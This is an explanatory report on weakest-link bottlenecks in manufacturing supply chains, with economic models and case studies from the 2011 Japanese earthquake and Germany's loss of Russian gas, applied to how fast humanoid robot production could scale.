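# Weakest-Link Bottlenecks in Manufacturing Supply Chains and the Speed of a Robot Buildout

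## How one missing input can stop a factory

A supply chain is the network of firms that turns raw materials into a finished product. Very few manufacturers make every part of what they sell. A car maker buys seats, brakes and chips from other firms, which buy foam, steel and silicon from their own suppliers, and the final factory assembles the parts. The factory cannot finish a car if even one small part is missing. In 2021, car makers around the world halted assembly lines because they could not get enough chips.

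The weakest link in such a chain is the input whose shortage limits the whole chain's output, however plentiful the other inputs are. Engineers also use the terms "binding constraint" and "bottleneck" for whatever limits output now. A bottleneck can be a part or a process, such as a testing station that every unit has to pass through.

Robots have many such pieces. Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, contains roughly 10,000 different parts, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. Several forecasters expect industry to make humanoids by the million within a few years of AI good enough to run them. Whether it can depends largely on whether the slowest input or the average one sets the pace of a buildout.

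### An invented pencil sharpener

Suppose a firm assembles 2,000 electric pencil sharpeners a week. The sharpener's *bill of materials*, the list of every part in the product and the quantity of each, includes one motor, two plastic gears at four cents each, eight screws, a cutter, a housing and a cable.

The sharpener firm, which does the final assembly, buys its gears from a moulding company. A supplier's tier is the number of steps it is from the final assembler, so the moulder, which sells directly to the sharpener firm, is a *tier 1* supplier. The moulder buys plastic pellets from a tier 2 firm, which buys raw resin from a chemical plant in tier 3. The sharpener firm knows the moulder well because it pays the moulder's invoices every month, but it may never have heard of the chemical plant.

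The firm has two suppliers for motors but only one for gears. Relying on one supplier for a part, or *single sourcing*, usually has an ordinary reason. A second gear mould costs money, and a moulder offers a better price for the whole order. The *lead time* for gears, from order to delivery, is six weeks. The firm keeps a *buffer stock* of gears, enough for four weeks of production, in case supply is interrupted.

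A new moulder's gears must first pass ten weeks of tests, because a slightly different plastic might shrink or crack after a few months of use. Testing and approving a new part, material or supplier before it is used in production is called *qualification*.

Now the moulder's building burns down. The firm finds another moulder the same day, tests its gears for ten weeks, then places an order and waits six more. The first new gears arrive after sixteen weeks, but the firm's stock runs out after four. The line stands still for twelve weeks, and the firm loses 24,000 sharpeners because it lacks a four-cent part. A sixteen-week stock of 64,000 gears would have cost $2,560 and prevented the loss, but the firm would have had to know beforehand which part to stockpile.

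### The fixed-proportions rule

The missing gears stop the line because nothing else on the bill of materials can stand in for them. Motors and gears are complements: the product needs them together, and more of one does little to make up for less of the other. Where the proportions are completely rigid, output follows a short rule. Divide the supply of each input by the amount that one unit needs, and take the smallest result. The economist Thijs ten Raa, in *Fixed Coefficients Production Function*, writes it as

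y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

where y is the attainable output, x₁ is the available amount of the first input, and a₁ is the amount of that input in one unit of the product. Ten Raa likens the a's to a recipe, and he calls the inputs with the smallest ratio the bottlenecks. The rule also carries the name of Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented it and who made it the cornerstone of input-output analysis, his method for tracking what industries buy from one another.

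Here is the rule at work on three of the sharpener's inputs.

| Input | Number in each sharpener | Weekly supply | Sharpeners this allows | Sharpeners allowed after motors and screws double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Gears | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Screws | 8 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The firm can make only 2,000 sharpeners a week because that is all the gears allow. If it doubles its supply of motors and screws, the average supply of the three inputs grows by two thirds, but output stays at 2,000 and the weekly surplus of motors rises from 1,000 to 4,000. If it doubles only the gears, output rises to 3,000, and motors become the binding constraint. An expansion can run into one constraint after another in this way, so the part that limits production of the first thousand robots may not be the one that limits production of the first million.

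The formula does not include prices, so a four-cent gear counts as much as the motor. A list of a product's most expensive parts is therefore a poor guide to what might stop its production.

The rule is less reliable for an industry or an economy than for a single firm. Ten Raa notes that input proportions tend to be fixed inside a firm, but they differ between firms. If another company makes sharpeners with metal gears, some customers will switch to it during the plastic-gear shortage, and the industry will lose fewer sales than the first firm does. The same applies to robots if one manufacturer's design avoids a part that another's needs.

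Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described something close to the rule in April 2026. He told investors that the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among the 10,000 would set the pace of Optimus output. Musk had reason to lower expectations, since Tesla had entirely missed his earlier target of roughly 10,000 robots in 2025, but the arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose each of 10,000 parts has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them arrive on time is then about 1 in 22,000. If each part's chance rises to 99.99%, the chance for the whole set is still only about 37%. Real factories do much better than this, partly because buffer stocks absorb most short delays. A new product has less protection, because its parts have never been mass-produced and its suppliers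 have little experience making them.

### Interruption, ceiling and delay

People say "bottleneck" for three kinds of trouble, and they call for different remedies.

An interruption is a sudden loss of existing supply, like the fire at the gear moulder. Tesla faced one in April 2025, when China began to require export licences for the rare-earth magnets in Optimus's arm motors. The magnet factories were intact, but the requirement changed who could buy from them and when. McKenna (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots* that licences for shipments to the United States would probably take at least six months.

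A ceiling is the most that existing capacity can deliver when everything works. The sharpener firm would hit one if demand rose to 5,000 sharpeners a week but the moulder could make only 4,000 gears, even running day and night without delays. For humanoids, the first ceiling seems to be the supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints that turn a motor's speed into turning force. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's current output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses. Manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so this ceiling had not yet limited production.

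A delay, the time before new capacity opens, can hold up a firm that has plenty of every part but is still building its second assembly hall. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to open in China, assuming unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Production then takes time to reach its full rate after the equipment is installed. By October 2026 Tesla had installed most of a line at Fremont, California, that could make a million robots a year, and early production had begun, but Musk thought reaching the full rate would take "a year, maybe longer", as Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. Chinese competitors may wait less. They can get actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints) and precision motors from an existing smartphone supply chain, whereas Tesla is building its manufacturing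 base from scratch, according to The Next Web.

A stock of spare gears will carry the sharpener firm through a fire at its supplier. It barely helps when the supplier's output is limited, because once the stock is used up, the firm is back to 4,000 gears a week. Raising that limit requires another mould, which takes time to make. In practice, different problems also occur together. Tesla had raised Optimus output about tenfold in the months before September 2026 but was still struggling with the robot's hands, automated equipment and suppliers, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. From outside the company, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from parts shortages and how much from the usual difficulty of learning to build something new.

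A forecast of production several years ahead depends mostly on limits to output and on delays. An interruption of a few months would delay a buildout but not change the level of production it eventually reaches, unless a government chose to prolong the interruption.

### The forecast to be tested

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of the arrival of AI that can do human cognitive work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), factories are making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Others expect slower growth. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.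 In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" will restrain the growth explosion.

The fast forecasts assume that thousands of inputs expand more or less together, though they acknowledge that this might not happen. Binder notes that the machine tools for building more robots are themselves in short supply at the start. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, tentatively puts the first doublings of the robot population at about a year each, but ends with the caveat that a single slow-improving type of equipment could hold back the rest. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, thinks that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, though he allows that it could take much longer. Converting a car plant provides a building and an assembly line, but the plant would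 still need a source of reducers. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid, so a billion robots would need 20 to 40 billion.

A more modest forecast of ten million humanoids a year within three years of a surge in demand is easier to check. That is about 600 times the output of 2025. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which the surge comes at the end of 2027, and they suppose that production has reached about 200,000 a year by then. Output would have to grow fiftyfold by the end of 2030, doubling roughly every six and a half months. But they expect only about two of those three years to be full-speed production, because much of 2028 would go into building capacity. To achieve the same growth in two years, output would have to double about every four months.

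The paper estimates annual humanoid production by the end of 2030 in two ways, and ten million is the low end of one estimate and the high end of the other. Applying the growth rates of past surges, such as weapons production in the Second World War, gives 10 to 30 million a year. Looking at factories and components gives 1.5 to 3 million as clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million as plausible if reducer capacity expands aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. The historical rates already include whatever bottlenecks the wartime factories ran into, but those were in tanks, aircraft and rubber, and a robot's may be more or less severe. Both estimates also assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion and that robots do not yet help to build robots.

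Assembly looks like the easier half of the problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing ten million humanoids a year would take around twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla is building an Optimus factory in Texas with a long-term planned capacity of ten million robots a year. Most of the factory's main steel structure was complete by September 2026, but it could reach that capacity only if all the parts arrived.

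### The order of the judgement

Judging the forecast takes several steps, and the early ones decide how much the later ones matter.

1. Test whether output really follows the scarcest input. If firms usually find a way round a missing part, a low ceiling on reducers says little about robots. Past shocks provide the evidence, including shortages that people feared and that stopped nothing.
2. Trace the suppliers below the first tier, down to materials such as the ultra-pure quartz and neon behind computer chips, since a robot maker's own list of suppliers ends long before the supply chain does.
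3. Count the stocks, and compare how long they last with how long a replacement takes.
4. Estimate how long new capacity takes to open, and whether another material or design will do in the meantime.
5. Allow for governments that cut off a supply on purpose. They can prolong an interruption that a market would have ended.
6. Calculate how many robots today's output of each part could support, how fast that number can rise, and which part is likely to run short next.
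7. Look past the three years, to whether a growing robot economy would keep the pace of its slowest input or of its average one, and to whether planners much more capable than people could get round a shortage that would stop everyone else.

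## Testing whether output follows the scarcest input

In practice, a sharpener firm without plastic gears can buy metal ones, redesign the gearbox, or make more of a model that needs fewer gears. The fixed-proportions rule leaves out these options and assumes the firm can only wait for more plastic gears.

Economists measure how well such options work using the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If gears become 10% more expensive relative to motors and firms respond by using 2% fewer gears per motor, the elasticity is 0.2. If firms keep using the same number of gears per motor, it is zero.

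### Halving one input of ten

The standard formula for output at any given elasticity is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and each x is the amount of one input, all measured as fractions of their normal levels. Each a is an input's normal share of spending, and the shares add up to 1. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the fixed-proportions rule. At σ = 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × xₙ^aₙ.

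If a product has ten inputs, each a tenth of the cost, halving the supply of one cuts output by about 20% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. At that elasticity, ρ is −4, so the scarce input's term is 0.5⁻⁴ = 16, while the term for each of the others is 1. The weighted average of the terms is 2.5, and output is 2.5 to the power −1/4, or 0.795 of its original level.

| Elasticity | Output after one input halves | Price of that input relative to the others | Its share of spending (10% before) |
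|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no upper limit | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 32 times higher | 64% |
| 1 | 93% | 2 times higher | 10% |
| 2 | 94% | 1.4 times higher | 7% |

Even a little substitution prevents most of the loss. Elasticities of 1 and 2 give almost the same output here unless the input disappears. If it does, output falls to zero at any elasticity up to 1, but only to 81% at an elasticity of 2.

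Economists usually call inputs complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The "weak links" that Jones and Tonetti expect to restrain growth are complements in this sense. The last column of the table shows why 1 is the dividing line. Below 1, the price of a scarce input rises proportionally more than its quantity falls, so firms spend more on less of it. An outsider can often check this from price data. If the supply of a part halves and its price only doubles, the part is not much of a bottleneck. The check fails where long contracts hold prices down, or where a firm makes the part itself, so it has no market price.

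### The O-ring model

The CES function is about amounts. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model about mistakes, which he named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A product in this model takes n tasks, and workers complete each task i successfully with probability qᵢ. Expected output is proportional to the product of the probabilities:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

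If each of ten tasks succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed together about 90% of the time. If one task's success rate drops to 50%, that figure falls to about 46%, so output roughly halves, as it does under fixed proportions when one input halves. Improving any of the other nine tasks would then add nothing under fixed proportions, but in Kremer's model, raising one of them from 99% to 100% still adds 1% to output. That 1% is worth most in a factory where everything else already works. A robot maker whose problem is defects can therefore gain by improving any step, while one that has run out of reducers can gain only by getting more of them.

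Spare suppliers reduce the compounding risk of missed deliveries. *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development* (Brummitt, Huremovic and colleagues, 2017) models a firm that needs a certain number of inputs, can order extra, and produces if enough arrive. Suppose each supplier delivers 90% of the time and the product needs ten inputs. With ten suppliers the firm succeeds 35% of the time, and with twelve, 89%. A real factory would benefit less from two extra suppliers, because the model lets any spare input replace any missing one, and a spare motor can't replace a gear. If each of the ten parts needs its own backup, the firm must keep twenty suppliers to reach about 90%. Brummitt and colleagues also find that firms in a very reliable economy stop paying for spares, which leaves them exposed to disruptions.

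### Hulten's rule

A much older result, derived by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978, suggests that cheap inputs have little effect on output. Under Hulten's rule, a small shock to an input changes total output in proportion to that input's share of spending. Losing 10% of an input that takes up 1% of spending reduces output by about 0.1%. The reasoning is that firms buy an input until the last unit is worth just what it costs, so the price measures what they would lose by having slightly less.

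The price does not show what they would lose by having much less. In the ten-input example, Hulten's rule predicts a loss of 6.7% at every elasticity, which is right only at an elasticity of 1. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed that the rule fails for large shocks when inputs are complements, because the input's share of spending climbs as it becomes scarce. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a correction based on their work:

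change in output ≈ (old share + ½ × change in share) × change in input

Changes in output and input are measured in logarithms. For a 30% cut in Germany's gas imports, the old share was put at 1.2% and assumed to quadruple to 4.8%. Hulten's rule alone gives a loss of about 0.4%, and the correction raises it to about 1%. In the ten-input example with an elasticity of 0.2, the corrected formula gives 23%, close to the true 20%.

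The correction depends on how far the scarce input's share of spending will rise, which nobody knows before the shortage. Past cases give some idea. According to Moll and colleagues, spending on oil rose from about 1.5% to 7% of world output in the oil shocks of the 1970s. They also use the formula in reverse to check other forecasts. If a predicted collapse would require gas to take up 20% of a country's spending, the prediction probably assumes too little substitution.

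### The 2011 earthquake

Measuring an elasticity is hard because prices and quantities usually change for many reasons at once. The earthquake and tsunami that struck northeast Japan on 11 March 2011 gave economists an unusually clear case to study, because they unexpectedly stopped factories that made parts for firms around the world.

*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) studied the American operations of Japanese companies. These American plants were undamaged, but imports from Japan made up 22% of their input costs on average, compared with 1% for other firms. The researchers linked US customs records to ownership data and compared the Japanese-owned firms, month by month, with other multinationals of similar size and industry. They had no monthly output figures, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in.

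Output fell immediately, and by about the same percentage as imported inputs. At the low point, in May 2011, the stand-in for output was 53% below its earlier level. Separate plant records for the car industry show a similar drop. Production at Japanese car makers' North American plants was almost 60% below trend that month and did not return to normal until about September.

A fall in output that matches the fall in one input does not by itself prove that the inputs were complements. A firm that lost half its Japanese parts and then cut its workforce and other purchases by half would show the same pattern at any elasticity of substitution. But Boehm and colleagues found that the firms had kept most of their American workers, who added little to output without the parts.

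Using data from the six months on either side of the earthquake, they estimated an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials, and of 0.03 between materials as a whole and the plants' own labour and equipment. For firms without Japanese owners, the elasticity between Japanese and other materials was between 0.42 and 0.62. One likely reason for the difference is that Japanese-owned plants bought mostly from their own parent companies, which presumably made specialised parts for them. The shortness of the disruption probably mattered too, because plant managers have little reason to approve a replacement for a part they expect to have back within months.

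Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied firms inside Japan over a full year. *Supply Chain Disruptions* combines a credit agency's records of who bought from whom with the sales of some 750,000 firms. It identifies about 21,000 firms in the disaster area and compares the sales growth of their customers and suppliers with that of firms further away in the network.

| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Loss of sales growth in the following year (percentage points) |
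|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

These losses are small compared with the halving of output at the Japanese-owned plants in America, but sales growth at the firms in the disaster area was itself only 3.3 points lower than in the rest of the country. Their customers lost about as much as they did, so the small losses don't show that most customers found other suppliers. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that firms could not find good enough alternatives to protect themselves fully, at least in the short run.

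Small losses at many firms also add up. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, yet the researchers estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off national growth in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss would have been 0.21 points.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.18 between different material inputs, which would make the average part mildly replaceable within a year. The estimate is much less informative about the part that is hardest to replace, because the calculation treats every supplier as equally easy to replace. They say that real supply chains probably mix suppliers that are easy to replace with makers of custom parts that are not. The average can be above 1 even if a few parts have elasticities close to zero, and under fixed proportions a shortage of one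 such part is enough to limit output.

### Parts made for one customer

Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat had tested this difference between parts in 2016, using natural disasters in American counties and the customer lists of large listed companies. According to Carvalho and colleagues' summary, disasters at suppliers caused substantial losses of output at their direct customers. They also hurt those customers' other, undamaged suppliers, but only if the damaged supplier made something specific to the customer and hard to replace.

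The harm to these other suppliers is good evidence that the parts are complements. If the sharpener firm could use more motors in place of its missing gears, the motor maker would gain from the fire at the moulder. When the line stops instead, the motor maker loses orders too. In a robot shortage, falling sales at the makers of plentiful parts would be an early sign that some other part is limiting assembly.

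Ferrari and Pesaresi (2026), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, model suppliers who choose how closely to tailor a product. A more tailored product is better and earns more, but it suits fewer buyers. In the model, suppliers tailor too much because they ignore the losses that other suppliers suffer when the final product cannot be made. The weakest link is then the input most likely to be disrupted and not replaced, which may be an input that seldom fails. Suppose the sharpener firm's cable supplier fails one year in ten, and the firm cannot find a replacement one time in 20. The gear moulder fails only one year in fifty, but the firm cannot find a replacement half the time. The yearly chance of a stoppage is 0.5% from cables and 1% from gears, so the gear moulder is the bigger risk even though it fails less often.

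### German industry without Russian gas

The most prominent case on the other side is Germany's loss of Russian gas. In 2021 Russia supplied 55% of the gas Germany used. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, German politicians and business leaders argued over what a sudden cut-off would do. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the country's worst crisis since the Second World War. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations forecast that a cut-off would reduce output by 6% to 12%. Moll, Schularick and several other economists forecast a loss of 1% to 3%.

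Their argument relied on the CES function. If gas takes up 1% of spending and the elasticity of substitution is zero, a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20%. At an elasticity of 0.05 the loss is 2.7%, and at 1 it is 0.2%. Rounding an elasticity of 0.05 down to zero would therefore overstate the loss more than sevenfold.

Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them through its main pipeline at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in earlier years, and industry used 26% less. If every industry had needed gas in fixed proportion to its output, industrial production would also have fallen by about 26%. Moll and colleagues found that output fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, and only slightly in the rest of industry. The German economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and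 then stagnated.

Engineers who said they could not do without gas may well have been right about their own plants, but much of the adjustment took place elsewhere. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas, at its main German site and replaced it with ammonia from its plants abroad and from other countries. German factories that needed ammonia kept working. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if each firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, the economy as a whole can have an elasticity of substitution of 1, because production shifts between firms.

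In a comment published alongside the paper, James Hamilton agreed with most of this but pointed out that the simple CES calculation assumes all workers and machines stay busy, which rules out a recession. He also thought the outcome was mild mainly because Germany did not have to adjust alone. Its monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres, but it also passed much less gas on to its neighbours, so its net loss was only about 2 billion.

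The German case is a weak guide to a shortage of robot parts, partly because Germany could import gas and ammonia from the rest of the world. A robot industry that already buys the entire world output of a reducer has nowhere else to get it.

The loss also depends on the size of the shortfall. With a 1% share and an elasticity of 0.05, the formula gives a loss of 2.7% when gas falls by 20%, 6% when it falls by 25%, and 36% when it falls by half. A low elasticity therefore does great harm only when the shortage is severe. A forecast of ten million humanoids a year implies a severe shortage, because building them would take about twenty times as many of the scarcest reducers as the world now makes.

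### Over how many months?

Part of the disagreement between the Japanese and German evidence comes from how long firms had to adapt. A glass maker cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German glass maker did switch, given time. Economists call the tendency for elasticities to grow with time the Le Chatelier principle. The season also helped Germany, because households use little gas in summer. Even a cut-off in April 2022 would have left industry several months to adapt before winter, and Moll and colleagues calculate that the country's gas stores would still have been 25% full when winter ended.

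Estimates for material inputs also rise with the length of the period studied. Carvalho and colleagues compare their one-year estimate of 1.18 with estimates of 0.2 to 0.62 over a few months, from Boehm and colleagues, and 4.7 to 8 over seven years, from a study of Indian factories. The studies cover different countries and kinds of input, and the Indian one compares broad categories of material, so the estimates are not directly comparable, but the upward direction is probably right.

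Robot forecasts depend heavily on the assumed elasticity of substitution. Suppose, for illustration, that reducers make up a tenth of a humanoid maker's spending, and that the world makes enough reducers for 500,000 robots and enough of every other input for ten million. The industry would then make 500,000 robots at an elasticity of zero, about 890,000 at 0.2, and 7.4 million at 1.

Each of these figures implies a particular robot design, so an engineer can judge them better than an economist can. To make 890,000 robots, manufacturers would have to cut the number of scarce reducers in each robot to a little over half of what they use now, which might be possible after a redesign or with another type of gearbox in the less demanding joints. To make 7.4 million, they would have to cut it to about a fifteenth, which would take something close to a new kind of robot.

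So before calling an input a weakest link, a forecaster should estimate how many months it would limit production. That estimate has to include the search for a new supplier, which takes most companies about three months according to a McKinsey report that Ferrari and Pesaresi cite, as well as any redesign and the qualification of the new part. If this takes nine months, the part can stop production for most of a year but will not decide how many robots the industry makes in the third year of a buildout. If it takes five years, and the supply of the original part cannot grow faster either, output follows that part for the whole period of the forecast.

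## Tracing suppliers below the first tier

After a fire at its only gear moulder, the sharpener firm would probably split its next order among several moulders. This would protect it well against another fire at a moulder, but less against trouble further up the chain, because the moulders may all depend on the same plant without knowing it.

```
                  Tier 1        Tier 2            Tier 3
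                  Moulder A ─── Pellet maker D ─┐
Sharpener firm ── Moulder B ─── Pellet maker E ─┼── Resin plant G
                  Moulder C ─── Pellet maker F ─┘
```

Suppose each moulder has a 5% chance of a long stoppage in any year, independently of the others. All three would stop in the same year about once in 8,000 years. But if the resin plant has a 2% annual chance of a long stoppage, the firm will lose its gear supply about once in 50 years, and adding a fourth moulder that uses the same resin won't help.

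The shared plant also limits growth. Each moulder can honestly promise to double its output if it assumes it can buy more resin. If the resin plant can supply only a fifth more in total, the firm will get enough gears for 2,400 sharpeners a week instead of 4,000. A forecaster who adds up the expansion plans of a robot maker's direct suppliers can overestimate output in the same way.

### The chip plant at Naka

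Toyota had tried to reduce its dependence on a single supplier. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reports that in 1992 the company bought 74% of its electronic control systems, such as those for fuel injection, from Denso. By 2007 it had cut that share to 44%. The earthquake of March 2011 revealed that all of Toyota's suppliers of these systems used the same microcontrollers, the small chips that run a car's engine, brakes and airbags. The chips came from one factory, the Renesas Electronics plant at Naka. Honda's three electronics suppliers also bought the same chips from Naka.

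A car contains roughly 50 or more microcontrollers, and Renesas's Naka plant made about 20% of the world's supply for cars. The earthquake brought down walls and ceilings in the plant's clean rooms and wrecked hundreds of precision machines. Renesas first expected the restart of mass production to take six months. Carmakers, equipment makers and builders sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help, and the plant restarted in three months. Each chip takes about two months to make, so the plant shipped its first new ones in August.

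| Cars built in Japan, change from the same month of 2010 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | −63% | −52% | −63% |
| April | −78% | −49% | −81% |
| May | −54% | +1% | −53% |
| June | −16% | +2% | −51% |
| July | −13% | +15% | −19% |

Most of Toyota's assembly plants were far from the earthquake and undamaged. The company still cut its planned output up to June by 760,000 vehicles, though it made up much of the loss later in the year, according to Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*.

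Naka's share of this loss is hard to estimate. Toyota initially expected difficulty getting 500 parts from 200 locations, and it was still short of 150 in April and 30 in May. Its output was also recovering well before Naka shipped anything, so chips from stock and from other plants presumably filled part of the gap. Matsuo suggests that the shared source may explain why Toyota and Honda took longer to recover than Nissan. But WardsAuto's *March 11 2011 Day the World Stopped for Japanese Auto Industry* (2021) reports that Nissan was a Renesas customer too, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

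Toyota generally tracked its suppliers only to tier 2, and Renesas may have been in tier 4 or 5. But Matsuo finds it hard to believe that nobody at Toyota knew about the dependence, and thinks that Denso at least must have known. He gives two reasons why the two companies might have accepted it. Denso wanted fewer than one defective chip in a million, and few chip makers could manage that. Each buyer also wrote its own software for a particular chip, and another maker's chip might respond at a slightly different speed, which matters in a brake or a fuel injector. Using a second chip would have meant writing and testing the software twice.

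Toyota's recovery from a 1997 fire had given it some reason for confidence. The fire halted production at a plant of Aisin Seiki, a direct supplier that made 80 to 90% of several of Toyota's brake parts. Other suppliers took over the work, and Toyota was back to nearly normal within six days. Toyota then decided to stay with a single supplier. Microcontroller production is harder to move than brake parts, which many workshops can machine, because it needs a particular production line that the customer has certified. When Renesas needed an outside plant to make Naka's chips, it chose one formerly owned by Hitachi, Renesas's own former parent, because some Renesas engineers knew the equipment.

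### Two other plants that stopped

The same earthquake closed Merck's plant at Onahama, the only factory in the world that made Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter. Toyota, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all used it. Carmakers restricted orders for certain shades of black, red and other colours, according to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011). The plant reopened in early May, and in 2012 Merck began making the pigment in Germany as well.

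Onahama was an even narrower source than Naka because it had no competitor, but losing it did far less harm. Carmakers can't sell a car without an engine controller, but a buyer who can't get glittering black paint may accept plain black.

Analysts had expected a larger problem with plastics. Mitsubishi Chemical lost two ethylene plants at Kashima, nearly 10% of Japan's capacity, for almost ten weeks. Ethylene is the raw material for dozens of car components, but carmakers found other sources, WardsAuto reports. It is a standard chemical, interchangeable between producers. A forecaster who finds a shared plant upstream therefore also has to check whether the final product needs that plant's output and whether anyone else makes the same thing.

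### How Toyota mapped its suppliers

Just Auto reported that at the end of 2011, Toyota asked its 200 or so primary suppliers to disclose their own supply chains, and that it built a database of 1,500 essential factories and items. SCDigest's *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan* (2012) reports that some suppliers did not want to disclose everything.

In 2013 Toyota and its tier 1 suppliers developed a larger system called Rescue, which maps each component's supply chain separately. For a car light, it shows who makes the lens, who treats the lens surface, who supplies the resin, paint and additives, and where each factory is. By 2019 it covered as many as 400,000 suppliers. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan* gives a much lower figure of some 30,000 factories, as far up as tier 10. The two figures probably measure different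 things, but in both accounts the map goes far beyond tier 2.

The system made Toyota much faster at identifying supplier problems. The company told Williams (2021, *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*) that it could now assess a disaster's effect on its suppliers in half a day, compared with about two weeks in 2011.

Toyota was slower to find substitutes. A year after the earthquake, analysts saw no major changes in its supply chain, and WardsAuto reported that most of the early ideas, such as larger stocks at the car plants, had proved too expensive or impractical. By 2019 Toyota had alternatives for most parts, but not for some that need complex processing, such as chips, which it decided to stockpile. Another earthquake near Fukushima in February 2021 affected Toyota much less than the 2011 one had, although some suppliers still had no backup ready.

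### When every link gets slightly weaker

The failure at Naka was a large shock to one plant. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2021) studies what happens when every supply link in an economy becomes slightly less reliable at once, as it might if credit tightened or courts stopped enforcing contracts.

In their model, each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Any link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. A firm can produce if, for every input, at least one working link leads to a supplier that can itself produce. If r is the share of firms able to produce, then in a very deep supply chain

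r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

A supplier delivers with probability xr, because it must be able to produce (probability r) and its link to the firm must work (probability x). All n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ, so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm needs all m inputs, so it can produce with probability (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ. For a chain of limited depth, the calculation starts with makers of standard goods, who can always produce (r = 1), and applies this formula once for each tier.

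The table shows the results for two inputs with two suppliers each.

| Chance that a link works | Firms able to produce, 3 tiers | 10 tiers | Unlimited tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 85% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 90% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 82% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

In the unlimited chain, the share of firms that can produce falls abruptly from 79% to zero when x drops below 27/32, or about 84.4%. Losing a single percentage point of reliability can therefore stop all production. The threshold is lower when each input has more suppliers and higher when firms need more inputs.

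The collapse is sudden only when the chain of custom-made parts is very long. With ten tiers it is steep but not instant, and with three it is gradual. A robot's supply chain probably reaches standard goods such as steel and copper wire well before the tenth tier, so the three-tier column may be more accurate for most of its parts. But the model draws each firm's suppliers from an unlimited pool of small firms, so two chains never lead back to the same plant, and the model leaves out the added risk of a shared source like Naka.

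Elliott and colleagues find that, under a range of conditions, firms' choices leave the whole network at the threshold, where a planner would never put it. Each firm pays for reliable links only as far as its own profit justifies, and ignores the benefit to firms further down the chain.

Real links also differ in strength, and Ferrari and Pesaresi give a reason why the input disrupted most often may not be the weakest link. A supplier that expects to keep its customers for years has more to gain from tailoring its product to them. One that often loses customers to disruptions gains less, so it makes a more standard product, which is easier to replace. In their model, reliable suppliers therefore tend to make the parts that are hardest to replace. So if one robot maker buys standard bearings from an earthquake zone and another buys a custom gearbox there, they can face very different risks.

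### Measuring the risk in real economies

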